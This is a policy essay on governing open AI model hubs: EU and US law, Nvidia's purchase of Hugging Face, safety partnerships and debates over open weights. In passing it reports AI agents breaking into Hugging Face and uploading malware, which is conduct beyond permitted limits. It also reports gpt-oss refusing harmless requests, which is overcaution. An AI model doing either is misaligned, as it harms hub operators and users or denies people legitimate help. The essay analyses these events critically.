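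Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hubs to give anyone an easy electronic way to report illegal content. If a hub removes or demotes something, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader a "clear and specific statement of reasons". Uploaders and people who report content can use a free complaints system and then take the case to an outside dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Users can also complain to the national regulator, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

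Two other articles are directly relevant to Nvidia's conflict of interest. Article 14 requires a platform to apply its own rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", so a rival whose model was delisted would have a reasonable basis for complaint. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the "main parameters" behind its recommendations. Small companies are exempt from many of these duties, but Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million is well above the limit.

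The strictest duties, including yearly outside audits, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, though the legal count would include visitors without accounts. Delangue wants to reach 100 million in the next few years, which could bring the hub under those rules.

The Digital Services Act's main weakness here is that it deals with illegal content. A model that produces images of child abuse may well be illegal, but a model that doesn't refuse requests usually isn't, so whether to host it is mostly a matter for the hub's own policy.

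### US law

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives hubs strong protection. It provides that an online service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what other people post, and it also protects good-faith removals. How far it covers AI models is unsettled, but anyone suing a hub over an upload, or over its removal, would probably have to overcome that protection first.

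The states have concentrated on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing weights counts as deployment. A hub that only hosts such a model has no duties under the Act because it did not train the model.

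Covered companies with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and only the attorney general can bring the case. If a developer wrote its promises to a hub into its framework, breaking them could violate state law, even without a contract. However, developers might promise less if they could be fined for breaking their promises.

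New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places similar duties on large developers. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Like California's law, it leaves enforcement to the state.

California's law on sexual deepfakes comes closer to covering hubs. Since January 2026, it has let victims sue people who knowingly help others make or spread such images. It also puts pressure on companies that keep supplying a deepfake pornography service more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it. No court is known to have ruled on whether a downloadable model counts as such a service.

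### What the authorities have done about the July break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and considers the attack a foreseeable result. The court has not ruled on these claims. But the case shows that a state can sue either partner over an incident, even if the developer and the hub have settled their differences and issued a joint statement.

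The European Commission has moved more slowly. According to The Next Web, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers doubt that it has the power to do so. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research and testing of models "prior to their being placed on the market", and Delangue told CNBC that an unreleased model had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest for the kind of testing that caused the harm, and a contract between developers and hubs would be especially useful for governing it.

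### Who should make the decisions

Partners that want to avoid lawsuits need a trusted way of making decisions between themselves. Existing arrangements offer several models:

| Who decides | Example | Independence | Speed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company alone | Hugging Face's removals | Low | Hours or days | High on its own site |
| A non-profit with partners | ROOST | Medium; technology companies fund it | Weeks or months | High in online safety, with few staff |
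| An industry foundation | The PyTorch Foundation, which owns Safetensors | Medium; members pay for their influence | Months | High in software |
| A formal standards body | CEN and CENELEC, which write European standards | Fairly high, though companies supply many of the experts | Years | Broad |

A company has to handle urgent cases itself because nobody else can act quickly enough. When an AI agent uploaded malware in November, Hugging Face acted the same day, before a committee with members from a dozen organisations could have met. But if a company makes decisions alone, it also judges complaints about its own conduct.

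ROOST is independent of any single hub, and people can inspect and improve what it publishes. But it depends on companies it might one day need to criticise, since its founding backers include OpenAI and Google. It also cannot make a hub use its tools. So it is better suited to writing shared policies and building classifiers than to ruling on disputes.

A foundation can keep a shared tool going after its maker loses interest in it. Nvidia will not own Safetensors when it buys Hugging Face, because ownership has already moved to the PyTorch Foundation. But maintaining a file format does not require deciding whether a model is too dangerous to host, and foundation members who compete with each other may find it hard to agree on such decisions.

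Formal standards carry the most weight with regulators but take the longest to develop. The European Commission wanted CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Open models improve a lot in a year, so a standard that named particular tests could be out of date by the time it was published. Rules for keeping records and reporting incidents would stay useful for longer.

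No single body does all of this well, so hubs should divide the work. Hugging Face could keep making urgent removals itself and send disputed ones to an outside panel with the power to reverse them. Meta's Oversight Board works roughly like this for individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, and is funded through a separate trust that Meta pays into. A panel for models would need people who understand cybersecurity and biology, and a deadline of perhaps 30 days for its decisions. It should automatically review any decision to delist or restrict a model that competes with Nvidia's, and a random sample of decisions to leave reported models online. The sample would show whether the hub was too lenient, which appeals from uploaders would not reveal because uploaders don't appeal decisions in their favor.

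### Records to publish each year

Outsiders could check most partnerships from a few pages of records:

- The current agreement, with any changes to its terms and the dates when members joined or left.
- Every promise that fell due during the year, and whether the partner responsible kept it.
- The number of reports, removals, restrictions and successful appeals, with the typical time to a decision and separate figures for models made by the hub's owner.
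- The names of outside evaluators, who chose and paid them, and what they were not allowed to examine or publish.
- Each serious incident, with the dates when each partner first noticed it and told the others.
- The money, computing and model access that the partners gave one another.

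## How open-source communities have responded

Partners can publish all of these records and still annoy the people whose models their decisions affect. Those people want different things, though announcements tend to call them all "the community". Independent model makers retrain, merge or compress other developers' models. Academic groups study models and sometimes train their own, companies build products on them, and hobbyists run them at home. A company that sells hosting for open models gains from anything that makes customers trust those models, while a hobbyist may see an access form only as a delay. Hugging Face's staff often argue for community control of safety, but their employer is a partner in many of the arrangements.

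### What surveys show

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers around the world in May 2026. SlashData reports that among developers adding AI features to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of the developers using open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

Mozilla also asked 1,411 developers about the obstacles they faced with open models. The most common were computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). The second category is the closest to an opinion about safety, but it is broad enough to include both a bank's worry about customer records and a developer's worry about helping a hacker. In South Asia 39% of respondents chose it, compared with 18% in Greater China, so the community may not have a single view. Developers who had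 given up on open models named cost and compliance about as often as those who still used them, but more often reported trouble running the models.

Other surveys are less detailed on this subject. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* draws on a survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. In a 2025 developer survey covered in Digitalisation World's *Are young developers the driving force behind open-source AI?*, 66% of respondents trusted open-source AI, a larger share than trusted proprietary models.

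These surveys mostly reach professional software developers, and their main results concern use, cost and trust. Someone can trust open models in general and still dislike how a hub removes them. Opinions of particular partnerships come mainly from blog posts, forums and open letters, which attract people with strong feelings or a commercial interest.

### Reactions to OpenAI's open models

Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face responded to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that applies a written policy, within a week of its release. They welcomed it as a sign that OpenAI had accepted the open-source community's old argument that "safety cannot scale if it remains proprietary". Their main reservation was that OpenAI's own policies stayed private.

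They also listed what they wanted next:

- safety benchmarks that researchers and communities develop together
- shared categories of risk and well-being
- tests for social and relational harms
- public registries of safeguards that communities have made
- testing by ordinary users as well as experts
- governance by more than companies

The reservation about OpenAI's policies is fair, because a small site that has never moderated anything would learn a lot from seeing what an experienced team does and doesn't allow. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, points users to a guide on writing a policy, which is useful but doesn't replace real examples. OpenAI could reasonably worry that publishing its current policies would help people evade them, but it could publish an old policy along with the cases used to test it.

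Pistilli was a friendly critic who had appeared at the launch and whose employer was helping to organise the hackathon. In a post on Hugging Face about an earlier essay, she called community-driven safety promising but accepted that some cases would still need top-down measures.

In August 2025, some people who ran the original gpt-oss models at home complained on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for such users, that the models refused harmless requests and spent part of their reasoning checking whether OpenAI's rules allowed an answer. Forum posts cannot show how often this happened, because users who got a normal answer had no reason to write about it. The models' millions of monthly downloads suggest that many people found them useful anyway.

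The complaints still matter for safety because a user who is tired of refusals can switch to an uncensored version, which will also answer the requests that OpenAI had good reason to block. A hub could show how often a model refuses harmless prompts as well as dangerous ones, so that a developer could not look safe just by making its model refuse a lot.

### Reactions to the newer partnerships

The Base Labs partnership seems to have attracted almost no public comment, and people had very little to comment on. Mozilla's survey gives some support to Base Labs' view that organisations distrust open models. But if the developers who gave up on open models did so mainly because the models were hard to run, better safety tools alone may not win many of them back.

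The Open Secure AI Alliance got much more attention, partly because of when Nvidia announced it. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) interpreted the alliance and an open letter published three days earlier as an attempt to stop the US government from cracking down on open models. That reading fits the alliance's own request to policymakers. A political aim wouldn't make the members' security tools less useful, but a developer who disagrees with it might not want to join.

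### The open letter of July 2026

The argument over banning open models started before the break-in at Hugging Face. On June 19, Lambert and Xu (2026) published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be a Mistake* on their own newsletters after many media outlets turned it down. Some of the world's largest technology companies were making the same argument five weeks later.

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled leading American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Then OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear in an interview with Fortune that he did not support a ban (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

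The first version of the letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out the next day with 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend. By August 2 there were 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, has a longer list of signatories. It includes several organisations well known to hobbyists and independent model makers, such as EleutherAI, Nous Research, Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth. All three members of the Base Labs partnership signed, though Base Labs did so through Baseten. The list also includes Comcast, DoorDash and Uber, which few people would consider part of an open-source community. It has no universities or individuals, and none of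 the main Chinese developers whose models the proposed ban would have covered. Ai2 and Thinking Machines, two American makers of open models, are also absent, though that does not prove they disagree with the letter.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue that a ban is the wrong response, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability that they can run and adapt themselves. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, one failure affects many people.

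The July break-in supports part of this argument, since Hugging Face had to use an open model to investigate it. But one attack cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, especially when the attacker was not using one.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, though he agreed with more of the letter than the public debate suggested.

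| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open models? | No | No; a ban on use by US businesses would not stop criminals |
| Can a developer take back released weights? | No; they are beyond its control | No, and it is very hard to add safeguards or monitor use |
| Who gains more from wide access? | Defenders need it to keep up | Attackers may gain at least as much |
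| Should developers test models before release? | They favour rigorous testing but do not call for a legal requirement | Yes, by law, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| What about distillation (training one model on another's outputs)? | A normal technique; act only against unlawful uses | Crack down on it at industrial scale |

The main disagreement is about who benefits from wide access and whether safety tests should be compulsory. On the first point, Amodei's best example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. The letter contains no answer to this, since its only concrete example of defenders needing open models concerns cyberattacks.

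Amodei acknowledges that compulsory testing would need to be global, so China would have to take part. Otherwise a developer could skip the tests and post its weights on a hub abroad.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. By then, some people were looking for an alternative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepted that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, but called for the United States to make safer open models a national priority. He argued that the country would otherwise leave the field to China, which makes most of the capable open models. His proposal depends on methods that researchers have not yet perfected.

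A company's signature is also weak evidence of what its employees think. On July 28, staff at several AI companies published a separate letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The two letters are compatible, but someone who read only the first might think that people at these companies were mainly worried about too much regulation.

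### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Published reactions to the purchase come mostly from executives and analysts, and many are favourable. Babak Pahlavan, chief executive of NinjaTech AI, argued in Enterprise AI World's *AI Industry Leaders React to NVIDIA Buying Hugging Face* that open weights need a home and that Nvidia wants to keep proprietary models from taking over. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Axios that Hugging Face probably needed more money to grow (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Axios highlighted the question of whether Nvidia would steer developers towards its own products.

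Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave the most ambitious defence. Asked by reporters about competition law, he argued that the deal would spread power more widely because the companies behind proprietary APIs now hold so much of it, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. He may be right about the balance between open and closed models, but the purchase would make power among open models more concentrated. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE, and after the sale it would also own the site that ranks everyone's uploads.

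There is no known published measure of models or users leaving Hugging Face because of the deal. One would be premature, since the sale has not closed and Nvidia could not yet have changed how the hub works. Counting uploads to rival hubs would be misleading, because a cautious developer can post a second copy elsewhere without leaving. Better signs would be popular developers releasing new models first on another hub or no longer updating their Hugging Face pages.

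### Rules that only large companies can meet

Companies with big safety teams might write rules that nobody else has the resources to follow. ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* points out that small developers often lack the resources to build safety tools, struggle with ready-made ones that do not suit their projects, and sometimes cannot get ready-made tools at all. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says restricting open models may favour large AI companies. The named contributors to the alliance's draft SAFE guidelines on reporting incidents include no hobbyists or very small developers.

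The best answer is to base the duties on what a model can do. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to test only the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and academia. Most small developers would then have no testing to do. However, the exemption should not depend on the developer's size, because a small team can remove GLM-5.3's refusals and upload the result. Shared tools would reduce the cost for the few small developers that still had to test.

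No safety partnership is known to have imposed expensive tests on small developers, so this objection is mainly about the future. The rule Hugging Face adopted after pressure from Australia's regulator already applies to everyone, from Meta to a student. Its vague requirement to take "appropriate steps" is harder for a hobbyist to interpret than for a company with lawyers. Hugging Face could help by publishing a few examples of steps it would accept.

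### Safety as a way to limit competition

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He pointed out that the company has never released one, and called its complaints about distillation hypocritical because it trained its own models on pirated books. He also argued that limits on open models would lead developers to build on non-American ones.

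Anthropic has a financial interest in the outcome, but so do those on the other side. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Baseten, Together AI and several other signatories sell services for running them. Dismissing arguments because of a financial interest would rule out almost everyone in the debate.

It is more useful to look at whom each proposal would burden. Compulsory testing would apply to Anthropic's models too, but Anthropic already has the staff for it and a new competitor might not. A crackdown on distillation would mostly hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese models, which would have protected American developers from competition. Together, these positions do not look like a simple plan to destroy the competition, but outsiders are right to check how any safety rule would affect rivals.

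Open weights make some of this checking easier. When Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits, anyone with enough computing power and skill could download the same model and repeat the tests. A partnership could pay a university laboratory to do this before a hub restricted a model based only on claims by a competitor of its developer.

### The hub as neutral storage

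Some people want a hub to store files and leave judgement to the user. They have good reason, because so many programs download from Hugging Face by default that one company's decision about a model affects much of the field, and the uploader may have no equally good alternative.

Hugging Face has always done more than store files. It recommends models, displays labels and scans for malware, which helps protect users who load those files. CivArchive, which publishes no content policy, is closer to neutral storage, and it kept many banned image models available.

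Hugging Face can treat developers equally without hosting everything. Removing a model trained to make sexual images of a real woman does not favour Nvidia over Huawei or Alibaba, but ranking Nvidia's models higher in search results would, even if the hub deleted nothing. People who worry about neutrality should therefore probably pay more attention to ranking than they do, particularly once Nvidia owns the site.

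### Legitimate uses of uncensored models

Mishcon de Reya lists authorised security testing, regulated work and the analysis of sensitive data among the professional uses of open models. Some of these are easier when a model does not refuse requests. A security team may need realistic attack code to test its company's defences, and a novelist may want a convincing villain. Safety researchers also need models that do not refuse. OpenAI had to remove gpt-oss's refusals before it could estimate the worst harm the model might cause.

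The break-in at Hugging Face shows that defenders need models that will help them and that they can run on their own machines, but not that these models must help with every request. The company used the ordinary GLM-5.2, with no known modification to remove its refusals.

Most of these uses also do not require anonymous downloads. If a hub required manual approval for uncensored versions of the most capable models, a security company or a laboratory could identify itself, and the novelist could use a weaker model. The requirement would burden independent researchers without a well-known employer, because reviewers would be most likely to reject them. The hub should give them a reason for any rejection and a way to appeal.

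Download counts do not show what people do with a model, so neither side can use a model's popularity to settle the argument. An access form could include a question about intended use. People planning an attack would lie, but the honest answers would at least show how many researchers and security workers depend on these models.

### How partners have consulted people

The clearest example of consultation is the hackathon that ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held in San Francisco in December 2025. *Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Shen and Jernite) describes three tracks: writing policies, testing models and applying them to real problems. Participants came from technology companies, non-profits and universities. An event like this can improve a tool quickly, but it favours people who can get to San Francisco. A policy written there for a classifier also does not change what a hub allows.

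Other channels are open to more people. Anyone can join the ROOST Model Community, comment on the draft SAFE guidelines or discuss a reported model on Hugging Face. Uploaders can appeal against some removals, but an appeal usually covers only whether the hub applied its rule correctly to one model.

Changes to hub rules are hard to trace to any of these community responses. When the cause of a change is known, it is usually pressure from an organization with more power. Hugging Face rewrote its terms after Australia's regulator raised concerns, and Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors.

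Expert review has a better record. OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on its gpt-oss tests, and both organisations published a count. The group drafting SAFE could similarly list the main comments it received and explain in a sentence why it accepted or rejected each.

In the survey from Digitalisation World, 57% of respondents enjoyed giving feedback on open-source projects, while 30% disliked dealing with AI companies. So partners would probably hear from more developers by posting a draft rule in a public code repository than by inviting people to a company event.

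Even then, they would mostly hear from people with strong opinions. Hugging Face could add a short survey of randomly chosen users. With 1,000 replies, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, although people who ignore surveys might think differently from those who answer. The survey could include separate questions about uploading, downloading and being the subject of a model, since a woman whose face appears in a deepfake model may never have had an account.
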